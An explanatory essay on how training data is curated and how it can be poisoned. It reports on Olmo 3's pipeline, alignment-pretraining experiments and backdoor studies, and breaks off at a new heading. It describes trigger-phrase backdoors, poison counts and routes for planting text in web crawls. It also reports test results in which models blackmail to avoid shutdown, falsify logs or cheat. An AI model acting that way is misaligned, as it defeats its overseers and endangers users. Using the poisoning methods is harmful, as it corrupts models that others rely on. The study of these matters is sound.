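# Curating AI training data for values and poisoning it: where the line falls

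## How training data is chosen, and what counts as poisoning

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting the next word across trillions of words written by people and, increasingly, by other models. Most of those words come from the public web. The choice of text affects both what the model knows and how it behaves, such as which claims it repeats, whose English it handles well, and how it describes itself and other AI systems. Developers therefore curate the text, which means they choose, filter and weight it, and sometimes write it themselves. Outsiders can influence it too, since anyone can put a page on the web. When an adversary manipulates training data to change a model's behaviour, security researchers call it data poisoning.

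An employee of an AI developer might add a few thousand stories to the training data in which an AI system tells the truth even though a lie would have served it better. Someone with the same goal but no tie to any developer might write similar stories and post them on public websites, hoping that a crawler will scrape them. Developers and private advocates both do this today. The two sets of stories could be identical, and a model would learn the same thing from either. Hardly anyone would call the developer's stories poison, but it is less obvious what to call the outsider's. It is even less obvious if the outsider is a government ministry, or if the stories teach loyalty to a party instead of honesty.

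People make choices at every step of producing training data, and some of those choices are about values even when they look like routine cleanup. The data therefore has no natural state to tamper with, so we can't distinguish the stranger from the developer by saying that only the stranger tampers with it.

### From web page to training text

Few developers describe in detail how they choose training data. The fullest recent account is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its data and tools along with its models.

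Everything starts with crawling, the automatic downloading of web pages. The Olmo developers took 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages, up to the end of 2024. They also ran a crawler of their own for academic PDFs. They started it from academic sites, kept it out of places where site owners had asked crawlers to stay away, and did not bypass paywalls. A crawl is already a selection, because many sites block crawlers and because the web itself is lopsided. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, an influential English dataset that Google researchers had made from one Common Crawl release, and estimated that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of its pages. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. (Hosting is a rough guide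 to authorship, since a Lagos newspaper may well rent a server in Virginia.)

Next, software strips out menus, code and layout, leaving plain text. This step determines what counts as part of a page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, replaced real reader comments with test text and found that 72% of it survived extraction with a standard tool. None of the text in automatically placed advertisements survived.

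The Olmo developers then applied filtering rules to 252.6 billion documents. They discarded pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and every page that their software did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion. Most of the discarded pages were junk by anyone's standard, but the language rule removed pages regardless of quality. This is practical for a model meant for English, though the model then learns about the rest of the world from what people happen to write in English.

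Removing duplicates cut the pool again, to 9.7 billion documents. Two thirds of the pages that had passed the rules were exact copies of others. The developers knew that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they deliberately discarded this information so that their own preferences, rather than how often people had copied a page, would determine which documents the model saw more than once.

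Weighting expresses those preferences as numbers. One classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics and another graded their quality on 20 levels, which yielded 480 bins. To set the share of each topic, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, fitted a regression that predicts test scores from the mixture, and took the mixture with the best predicted average. It gave a much larger share to science, mathematics and software than the web does. The developers influenced this result through their choice of tests, which gave priority to science, medicine, mathematics and code, although they didn't have to rank the topics by hand. When they used a different set of tests, the best mixture changed too.

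Within each topic, the developers then applied upsampling, which means repeating favoured text. Let *x* be a document's quality percentile, from 0 to 1, and *u(x)* the number of times documents at that percentile appear in the final data. The area under the curve, ∫*u(x)dx*, is the topic's average repetition, so an area of 2 gives twice as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the topic contains. The topic shares and the planned length of training determine the area, and the developers capped *u* at 7. In their published example, the bottom 40% of documents have *u* = 0, so they are dropped despite passing every earlier filter, and the top 5% have *u* = 7. About 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mixture, one in eighty of the starting documents and a third of those left after duplicates were removed.

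Last, developers add synthetic text, which a model has written or rewritten. In a later and smaller Olmo mixture of about 100 billion tokens, roughly 58% of the text is synthetic. For one component, the Olmo developers chose discussion forums they judged academically relevant and had an OpenAI model turn the threads into multiple-choice questions. The choice of forums, the wording of the instructions and the tendencies of the rewriting model all affect the resulting questions.

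### What the filters take out

C4 shows that a crude filter can have large unintended effects. To remove offensive language, its makers dropped every document that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, which was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In a sample of 100,000 rejected documents, Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientation raised the chance of removal more than mentions of race or ethnicity did. The researchers also sorted documents by dialect and found that the filter had removed 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

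The dialect labels come from a statistical model of tweets and census data, so they describe a document's language and can't identify its author. This limitation is too small to explain the gap between dialects. Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists of this kind and predicted that models trained on the filtered data would work worse for the people whose text was removed.

Developers now filter less by single words and more by lists of sites and trained classifiers. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports, sorted the methods for reducing harmful content into eight kinds, and ran seven filters on fresh Common Crawl samples to see which named people were removed. The word list behind C4 removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. Two of the three toxicity classifiers also removed women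 more often, though at much lower rates overall, while the third, Google's Perspective, removed the groups at nearly equal rates. Filters that compare a page with a reference collection such as Wikipedia removed more men. The skew therefore depends on which filter a developer chooses. Filtering has also become harder for outsiders to check. C4's developers published their scripts, which allowed Dodge and colleagues to release copies of the dataset with and without the filtering, but Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harm in the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

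"Quality" also has a narrower meaning than the word suggests. Olmo's quality classifier learned from positive examples made up of chatbot conversations, instructions with model answers, and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, with ordinary web text as the negative examples. High quality therefore means something like "resembles a helpful answer". Other developers ask a large model to grade pages for educational value, then train a small classifier to copy the grades. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, told to keep the information the same. The change in style moved about 5% to 7% of the pages from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier. Subject also affected the ratings, with science near the top. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025)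 found that one quality classifier favoured short texts, and concluded that such filters help mainly by removing bad pages, since the pages they keep don't particularly resemble the good examples.

*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) argues that models grade general quality inconsistently because the term is undefined, and instead uses separate classifiers for educational, scientific and offensive text. *TBDFiltering* (2026), a method for filtering web text, makes its value judgment explicit. Its grading instructions class misinformation, conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and hate speech as low quality, along with incoherent writing. Many people would endorse that rule, but a model still has to decide, page by page, what counts as a conspiracy theory.

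None of these filters checks who wrote a text or why, so the stranger's stories have a chance of getting into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated that chance for text posted in comment sections, using the same kinds of filter as Olmo 3. They multiplied three probabilities: that a crawled page has comments (3.4%), that a comment survives extraction (71.9%), and that the page then passes the rule-based, language and quality filters (5.5%).

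0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The estimate of about 0.13% is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo's data pool, which is 0.067%. It somewhat overstates the poster's reach, since it treats every page with a comment system as open to her. The filters gave little protection against planted comments specifically. With planted comments, 5.5% of pages passed, compared with 7.2% with their natural comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

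### Three stages of training

Where in training a text appears matters about as much as whether it appears. The first and longest stage is pretraining. Olmo 3's pretraining data came to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl. Midtraining follows, using a much smaller set of data that developers assemble to strengthen particular abilities. Olmo 3's midtraining set had 100 billion tokens and targeted mathematics, coding, question answering, following instructions and reasoning. Some developers, including Olmo's, then add a short phase on long documents. In post-training, the model becomes an assistant by imitating sample answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and practising tasks for rewards. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days of training for the original 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model.

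Developers teach values most openly in post-training, because someone has to say which answers are better. Midtraining may matter more for the two storytellers. A billion tokens of stories would make up less than 0.02% of Olmo's pretraining data but 1% of its midtraining data, and the Olmo developers recommend saving small but valuable collections for the later stage. A developer can put stories there, repeat them, and test whether they worked. The stranger controls none of this. Her text might reach midtraining, since more than a fifth of that mixture consists of web pages with high quality scores, but she can't arrange that or find out whether it happened. Even if the two share an aim and a text, the developer has far more power over the result.

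Outsiders can influence post-training too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US standards body NIST, points out that developers often collect sample answers and ratings from large numbers of people, any of whom could submit harmful ones.

### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also use a text without being trained on it. Many chatbots do this through retrieval, which means searching the web when a user asks a question and composing an answer from the question and the pages found. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine all its later output, and undoing the change may mean training again from scratch. Retrieval doesn't change the parameters, so a page loses its influence if it disappears or the search engine ranks it lower.

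The web data for Olmo 3 stops at 31 December 2024, so it can't include a page that first appeared in March 2025. A chatbot that runs on Olmo 3 can still quote that page if it has a search tool. When a chatbot repeats a website's claim, even with links, that is therefore poor evidence that the website was in the training data, although commentators often treat it as good evidence.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two routes by what an attacker controls. "Training data control" means inserting or altering training examples, and data poisoning relies on it. "Resource control" means altering documents or web pages that a model will read while it is running, and attacks that use it are classed as indirect prompt injection. Danet (2025) does not keep to this division. *LLM Grooming* uses its title phrase for the flooding of public sources with fabricated narratives, whether these reach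 a model through training or through retrieval. Danet contrasts this with classical data poisoning, which he describes as corrupting datasets that developers have curated. The contrast looks weak given how developers build their datasets. Most of Olmo's curated data, for example, came from a public web archive after a few processing steps.

### Who is the attacker?

The NIST glossary defines data poisoning as a poisoning attack "in which an adversary controls part of the training data". It defines poisoning attacks as those in which an adversary interferes with a model during training, for instance by inserting malicious data. A common aim is what the taxonomy calls an integrity violation, in which the system fails at its intended objectives and produces output that suits the attacker's objectives instead. The glossary defines dozens of terms, but not "adversary" or "attacker".

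European law has a similar gap. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures against attacks that try to manipulate the training data set, which the paragraph calls data poisoning. The duty covers only high-risk systems, and general-purpose language models have a separate chapter. The duty also does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

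Both definitions work well when the attacker is already known, as with a criminal who plants a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present). They don't help decide whether someone is an attacker. "Unauthorised" presumably refers to the company that provides the system, but the article doesn't specify whose authorisation counts, or what authorisation would look like for a web page. The stranger never asked the developer's permission, but the developer sent a crawler to collect whatever it found, and her stories passed the filters. That openness could be seen as a vulnerability she exploited or as the way the system is supposed to work.

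Some security researchers do state their assumptions. Graf and colleagues describe an adversary who has no access to the training process and who wants future models to produce specific claims, narratives or recommendations. The writer of the honest-AI stories fits that description, however kind her motives, but the developer with identical stories doesn't, because the developer has access. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, take this logic further. They define a helpful and harmless answer relative to the designer's objectives, and they accept that a designer might choose censorship or "an alternative truth". On their account, if a company trains its model to assert that elephants can fly, a user who is told this has received what the designer intended. They limit security to malicious outsiders and assign harm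 from a model's own failings to a separate field, safety, so on this view a developer can't poison its own model, whatever data it uses.

Defining poisoning by the presence of an adversary is a reasonable way to organise a security team, but it leaves out much of what is wrong with poisoning. C4 is the awkward case because its makers acted in good faith, yet someone who wanted to remove African American English from a training set could hardly have found a simpler tool than the one they used. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, acknowledges that training data can distort a model's output with or without an adversary. The NIST taxonomy excludes flaws that arise without one. Harder cases fall between attacks and good-faith curation, such as an employee who slips text in without telling colleagues, a publisher who slants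 an archive before licensing it, or a government that orders a developer to leave certain sources out. Neither definition settles whether any of these people is an attacker.

Some other test has to separate curation from poisoning, and there are five candidates. The first is intention, meaning what the person who added, removed or reweighted the text wanted the model to do, and to whom. The second is permission, meaning the developer's knowing acceptance of the text or of the influence on the data. The third is content and effect, which covers whether the text is true or otherwise sound and what it does to the model and the people who use it. The fourth is disclosure, which depends on whether people who rely on the model can find out what went into it and who wanted it there. The fifth is fair process, which depends on whether the people the model affects had a proper say in the choice, or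 at least a way to contest it.

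## Developers who add stories of well-behaved AI

In the clearest case of curation for values, a developer decides how its model should behave, writes text that describes or demonstrates this behaviour, and trains the model on it. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), OpenAI researchers Solaiman and Dennison describe doing this with GPT-3, then the company's main language model, which they trained further on a small "values-targeted" dataset. Under one set of instructions, the project's writers had to give "encyclopedic" answers that were factually correct, free of feelings and personal anecdotes, and 100 to 400 words long.

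Someone still had to decide which values to target, even though an encyclopedic tone sounds neutral. According to *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of value conflict in GPT-3, the OpenAI researchers used American and international human rights law as their standard. The study also notes that the result depends on the values of the engineers, the writers and especially the people who judge the model's output.

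Korbak and colleagues used human preferences much earlier, during pretraining, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). In one of their methods, conditional training, software scores each passage of training text and puts a marker in front of it that labels it good or bad. The model trains on both kinds, and developers later prompt it with the "good" marker. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of these experiments, reports that models trained this way throughout always resisted hostile prompts better than models that got the markers only in the last 330 million tokens.

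Neither project looked at training text about AI. The web has plenty of it, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers, and much of it describes AI behaving badly. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may act like the AI described in its training text. This idea is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of it. The paper takes the term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner, who warned in the essay's title that such data "might be poisoning our AI models". This kind of poisoning is unintentional, since novelists and safety researchers wrote the texts for human readers, and the researchers were mostly trying to prevent the behaviour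 they described.

### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining. The baseline version used this text unchanged. For a filtered version, the researchers used a deliberately broad keyword list to remove documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds, which came to 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The list also caught a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. Two other versions used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems in these documents behave well in one version and badly in the other.

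The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can either build in the developers' goals or secretly build in its own. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as more power or a way to avoid shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions using AI safety blogs, essays, podcasts and a textbook.

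The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the main questions but not for the held-out ones. For the last column, all four versions had been through the same post-training, and the researchers told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in the training data | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions, after post-training |
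|---|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The researchers suggest this is because the model trained on filtered data had hardly ever read about an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas the aligned documents often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

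The effect of the misaligned documents is less clear. Guessing between two options would produce 50%, so the baseline's 45% may partly reflect a small model's inability to tell them apart. The six-point increase might only mean that the model got closer to guessing, and on the held-out questions the misaligned documents made no difference. The effect was clearer in models that saw synthetic documents only late in training. Misaligned documents raised misaligned choices to 67% when added only in midtraining, and to about 74% when added only in a final stretch of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The increases on held-out questions were nearly as large. Aligned documents in the same final stretch cut misaligned choices to 1%.

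Post-training narrowed the gaps between the versions but didn't close them. The aligned version still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the baseline. Oddly, the version trained on misaligned documents throughout also fell below the baseline, at 21%. The researchers think early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But the models trained on misaligned documents only late did worse than the baseline, at 42% to 43%. At least at this scale, the same kind of text can make the finished model better or worse depending on when it appears in training.

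Training on the aligned documents seems to have made the models somewhat less capable. On seven standard benchmarks, the baseline averaged 49% after post-training, compared with 45% for the version with aligned documents throughout and 47% for versions that got them late. Most of the loss came from a few benchmarks. On easy science questions, for example, the score fell from 85% to 74% with aligned documents throughout, while the score for following instructions didn't change. Tice and colleagues consider the loss minimal. Some of it may be chance, because they could afford only one training run per version, at about $35,000 each.

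It is also unclear how much a developer with good post-training would gain from the aligned documents. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time under the same instruction, without any special documents. This is only a rough comparison, because OLMo 2 differs from the experimental models in many other ways. The aligned documents also gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful material starts to behave badly in general. All four versions became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them further on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

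### Documents written to match the test

The researchers had the aligned documents written to match the test, an advantage such documents would lack in ordinary use. For each of the 2,671 main questions, other language models produced about 2,800 aligned documents and almost as many misaligned ones. These were research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction passages and film summaries. In each, an AI faces a situation like the one in the question and takes one of the two actions, and the text explains why the AI rejected the other. Training on the aligned documents therefore in effect gave the model the answer to each question thousands of times in different words.

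Tice and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they wrote no documents for the 1,503 questions drawn from the textbook. The aligned version did just as well on those, so it had learned more than a list of answers. Still, the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same dangers. The held-out results are therefore evidence that the lesson carries over to new scenarios of the same type, but not of how a model would behave during a long task in which nobody lays out the options. The researchers couldn't test that because the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak.

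The researchers also tried ordinary fiction. One collection consisted of public-domain novels with kind AI characters added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a loyal AI companion. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name. Both did much worse than the matched documents. This may be partly because much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, but Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the main reason may be that the matched documents were more similar to the test.

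### OpenAI's replication

Korbak, by then at OpenAI, and colleagues there tried the same documents on a stronger model. Their paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compares three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The first copy trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), the second on 230,000 misaligned ones, and the third on neither. All three were then trained to reason using mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, partly by reinforcement learning (practising tasks for rewards). The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

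On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. OpenAI then ran seven chat tests that looked less like the documents. The aligned and misaligned copies scored similarly on five. The aligned copy did better on a blackmail test, and the misaligned copy did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the copy trained on no extra documents.

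Agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task instead of just answering, resembled the documents even less. They checked whether the model would secretly break rules, falsify logs or cheat on impossible coding problems. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly.

These results fit poorly with the idea that models simply imitate the AI characters they read about. The OpenAI researchers guess instead that any text about misalignment may make the subject more salient to a model and so help it learn good behaviour later. They also point out that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that it might have been better to add the documents during pretraining, and that documents about AI safety might make a model better at recognising tests rather than better behaved.

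The long reasoning training after the documents may explain much of the null result. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, on misaligned documents from the same collection, followed only by a short round of practice in using tools. They put copies of the model in a simulated fishery, where five agents share a lake and can exhaust it by overfishing. Groups of the original model sustained the fishery for the full twelve months in all five runs, while groups of the retrained model exhausted it in all 15. When a single retrained agent joined four original ones, only 5 of 15 groups sustained the fishery for the year. So documents about misbehaving AI can affect what a model does as well as how it answers questions, at least when little training follows.

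### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has been the most open about using such documents in its commercial models. In January 2026 it published *Claude's constitution*, which sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have and which anyone may reuse. Its staff had previously called this text the "soul" doc (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company turns the constitution into training data. A language model writes documents that discuss Claude and its constitution in the style of ordinary web text, along with stories in which an AI acts as the constitution recommends. Anthropic trains a model on these before training it to chat. It has applied the techniques in that post to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

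The work began after Claude 4 models, in a fictional test, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had covered ordinary chat but not situations where the model acts on its own, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters in dramatic stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is some of the better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment in a commercial model, although the name change could have affected behavior for other reasons.

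Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate in experimental models from 65% to 19%. The stories did not target blackmail or the other situations in the tests, so this result avoids the main weakness of the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's other experiments show that a test can mislead when it resembles the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero on the blackmail test because it had trained on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on thousands of examples in which an AI declined to misbehave only lowered the misbehavior rate on a set of three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

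Fiction therefore seems to have worked for Anthropic but failed for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic used larger models, and its stories describe the characters' reasoning and inner life, including how they set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which of these features matters and think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough.

The improvement also survived reinforcement learning in a small Claude model. This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding, but the two companies followed the documents with different training. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI trained mainly on mathematics and code.

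### When later training conflicts

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns ships' crews to trading runs. In one set of documents, dispatchers follow a charter that shares out the work fairly and ignores cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of these documents. Then they showed it 8,192 sample decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so either fairness or low cost could explain the choices. When fairness and low cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

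The researchers then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the sample decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the fair one. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

The documents also only partly taught rules that were missing from the sample decisions. In another experiment, the researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of those decisions. Adding the documents raised compliance with the two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Google model. The gains were smaller when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone applying them. This is worrying for developers who hope a written constitution will cover situations they can't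 demonstrate.

Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, mostly in a single artificial setting, and they expect that leading companies have better methods. Even so, their results help explain the others. Documents about a model's character seem to help most when later training agrees with them, and can lose much of their effect when that training conflicts with them or covers something else.

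### One method, opposite contents

The method works for values other than good ones. When Baines and colleagues used documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, the model chose profit 92% of the time, almost exactly as often as the other model followed the charter. Tice and colleagues generated their aligned and misaligned documents from the same questions and added them to the training data in the same proportion. The two sets differ in what the AI does and why. The researchers acknowledge that people with bad aims could use such techniques to give models their own values, and do not settle which values would be best.

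Few people would object to an AI that doesn't lie or blackmail, but people disagree about what else good character includes. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, recommends upsampling ethical writing from many cultures, because a model might otherwise inherit the outlook of one group, such as "AI researchers in San Francisco". People outside the large laboratories have also begun to choose which values to teach models. For example, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses synthetic documents to teach a model compassion.

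The method is the same for aligned and misaligned documents, and their content doesn't determine whether adding them is curation or poisoning. OpenAI's researchers knowingly trained a model on the misaligned documents to measure the effect, so it would be strange to say that they had poisoned their own model. It would be poisoning if someone had slipped the same files into OpenAI's training data unnoticed. Tice and colleagues have published both sets, so anyone can download either.

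The content of training documents also doesn't reliably predict their effect on a model. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a model on about 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave. In one document, an AI advises someone with jaw pain and a heavy left arm, possible signs of a heart attack, to rest and take ibuprofen. Each document explains that the AI behaves this way only in a research mode with an invented name. The researchers then trained the model to give dangerous advice while telling it that it was in this mode.

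The aim was for the model to associate bad behaviour with the mode and avoid it elsewhere. This partly worked. On tests that were unrelated to the advice and didn't mention the mode, the model gave misaligned answers 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a similar model that had not been trained on the documents. The benefit did not appear reliably in a smaller and a larger model, and a simpler technique that only changes the prompt did at least as well. Still, a reviewer who judged each document by how the AI in it behaved would probably have rejected the ones that helped.

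The same reviewer could also approve harmful data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports training models on examples that each showed behaviour appropriate to its setting. The models carried the behaviour over to settings where it was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29–51% afterwards.

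Even text that isn't about AI conduct can change how a model treats people. In their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues wrote matched sets of documents about why people use chatbots. A model trained on documents claiming that most users want to exploit others attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, while models trained on the other sets did so for at most 2%. The model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when these documents made up only 1% of the training text. The researchers point out that AI companies publish reports on fraud and other misuse of their products, much of which will end up in future training data. These reports make far milder claims than the experimental documents, but even an accurate report published in good faith might make the next model slightly more suspicious of its users.

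## Experiments in planting harmful training data

Security researchers study poisoning by poisoning their own models. They write text meant to make a model misbehave, mix it into clean training data, and measure the result. They imitate someone everyone would call an attacker, such as a saboteur who wants a model to fail on command. It is less clear how much such an attacker could achieve, or whether anyone who read the data would notice the planted text.

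### A backdoor from 250 documents

Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model like Olmo 3, with 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data, that would mean nearly six billion tokens of planted text, more than most attackers could hope to insert. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

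Each poisoned document began like ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the phrase appears in its prompt, then produces gibberish. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model's training data included about twenty times as much clean text as the smallest's, but this made little difference to whether the backdoor worked.

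Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, when they taught an open model from Meta to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

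These results don't show that 250 documents can change a model's values. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in other text, so little else in the training data contradicts what the planted documents teach. But a model learns its values from a vast number of documents and shows them in its answers to all kinds of questions, with no trigger. To change those values, an attacker would probably have to outweigh much of that text. Tice and colleagues spread documents about misbehaving AI through the whole of training, at about 1% of the data, which is more than 6,000 times the share of poison in the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. Misaligned choices rose only from 45% to 51%.

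Souly and colleagues make no claim about values either. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls the planted behaviours "low-stakes" and says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside analysis, concludes that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

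### Surviving post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then used only clean data to turn the model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing when the trigger appeared.

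The researchers gave each prompt 32 tries and counted a success if any of them worked, because a real attacker would also get many chances. By that generous measure, the backdoor in their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that could appear in a user's own request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. In two smaller models, the first kind of trigger worked on 51.9% and 13.1% of prompts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

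These results required far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents, and when the researchers cut that to 2,500 in a single training run, the rare-string backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. The planted behaviour was also one fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant equally durable behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as adding subtle flaws to whatever code the model writes. A change of values would be even harder to reduce to a fixed string.

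### From a comment box to a training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the training data. An outside attacker would first have to get it there, which Anthropic regards as the real difficulty. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment attempted on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned pages into the data.

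Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages visited would allow comments, and about 4,600 of the planted comments would survive text extraction. Rule-based filters would then keep 28.8% of those pages, language filters 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality filter 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters would keep about 5.5%, or about 250 pages.

Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage this, but by their own figures only 23% of the pages with comment systems let people post without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, the number of attempts needed rises from the headline figure to more than 800,000. The researchers also inserted their comments into archived copies of pages, to avoid harming real sites, so no moderator or spam filter had a chance to remove them. They tested only one developer's filters, and other developers may use different ones.

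Combining the two studies is also a problem because their planted texts differ so much in length. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 9,400 words, perhaps a thirtieth of the text that planted the gibberish backdoor. Nobody has shown that so little text is enough to plant one, so the 190,000 figure is best read as what it takes to get 250 pages into the training data, regardless of their effect on the model.

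### Teaching a model to prefer Boeing

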